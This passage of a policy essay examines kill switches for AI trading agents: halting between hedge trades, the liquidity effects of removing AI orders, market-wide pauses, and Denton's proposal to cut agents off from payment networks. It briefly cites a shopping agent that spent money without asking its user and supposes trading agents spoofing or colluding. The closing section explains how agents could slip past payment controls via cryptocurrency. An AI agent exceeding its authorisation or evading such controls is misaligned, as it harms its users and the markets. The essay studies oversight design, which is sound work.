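An agent often needs two trades to make one safe position. Suppose it buys £1 million of shares and plans to sell £1 million of index futures, so that a fall in the market costs the firm little. If the agent is halted between the two trades, the firm owns the shares without protection, and a 5% fall in their price costs it about £50,000.

The switch could instead allow only orders that reduce risk, but the exchange would need to know which orders those are. Selling the futures looks like a new bet to the futures exchange, although it protects the shares the agent has bought elsewhere. The firm's broker may know about both positions, but only if the firm uses the same broker for them.

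Even a correct list of permitted orders can cause problems. If the switch allows a hundred agents only to reduce their positions, and most of them own shares, then most of them can only sell. Knight would have faced a similar problem after a successful stop, because closing its positions meant selling $3.5 billion of some shares and buying $3.15 billion of others. A firm can sometimes avoid adding to the selling on the exchange by finding a private buyer for the whole block.

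### Withdrawn liquidity

A switch that removes AI orders removes their bids as well as their sales. Suppose the fall in price is proportional to the amount for sale divided by the amount that buyers want. If agents account for a share $s$ of the selling and a share $b$ of the bids, switching them off multiplies the fall by

$\frac{1 - s}{1 - b}$

The switch helps only when the agents' share of the sales is larger than their share of the bids, and which share is larger can change within minutes. If agents make 60% of the sales and 25% of the bids, switching them off shrinks the fall by almost half, but if those shares are reversed, the fall nearly doubles.

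Pausing trading for everyone avoids this problem and doesn't require anyone to identify the AI orders first. But it also stops innocent traders, and trading may move to markets that stay open. In 2010, for example, individual shares kept trading while the futures were paused. The halt therefore has to cover closely related markets too.

AI-specific controls may be most useful after a general pause. Exchanges could halt all trading, let people look for the fault, and keep the affected agents out when trading resumes. A fifteen-minute pause may not be enough, given that Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop a fault in their own router. Labels for model versions and practised procedures would make the search faster. The market would also have to reopen with enough buyers to replace the excluded agents, perhaps through an auction that collects orders for several minutes before setting a price.

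### Cutting off the money

Another proposal is to cut agents off from payment networks. Denton argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that this could act as a kill switch for AI agents in general. He works in the Bank of England's payments operations division but was giving his own views.

Denton reasons that an agent may run on computers in several countries, with no single machine to unplug, while payments pass through a small number of banks and networks. Those institutions already block transactions to enforce sanctions and rules against money laundering. He suggests registering the accounts that agents control, capping how much they can spend, flagging unusual transactions and preparing powers to cut off dangerous agents. Authorities could restore access if the fears proved exaggerated.

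Cutting off settlement suits an agent that buys things better than one that trades shares. Most US share trades settle one business day later, when the cash and shares change hands. Cutting off settlement at noon wouldn't cancel the morning's sales. The agent's firm would fail to deliver the shares, and the clearing house, which guarantees the trades, would have to obtain them elsewhere. A fault in one program could then cause the whole firm to default, especially if the firm settles all its trades through the same account.

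Denton's registration and spending caps would work better. A firm could give each agent a separate account with a fixed amount of money, and its broker could reject any order the account couldn't cover. The broker's check happens before the trade and needs no emergency decision. The cap limits how much an agent can trade but not how it behaves. Denton mentions a shopping agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking its user to confirm, which almost any spending cap would have allowed. A trading agent could spoof or collude with very little money.

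Cryptocurrency is the obvious way around such controls. Denton replies that most useful purchases still require ordinary money, so authorities can watch the points where people exchange one for the other, and that even decentralised networks tend to develop important hubs. This is a good answer for an agent that hires people or rents computers, but a weaker one for agents like those in DX Research Group's real-money trial, which traded cryptocurrency and could keep trading without converting anything into pounds or dollars. To stop such an agent, someone would need control over the trading platform, the agent's keys or the tokens it holds. Some issuers of stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value in ordinary money, can already freeze tokens at a particular address, but bitcoin has no issuer that could do the same.
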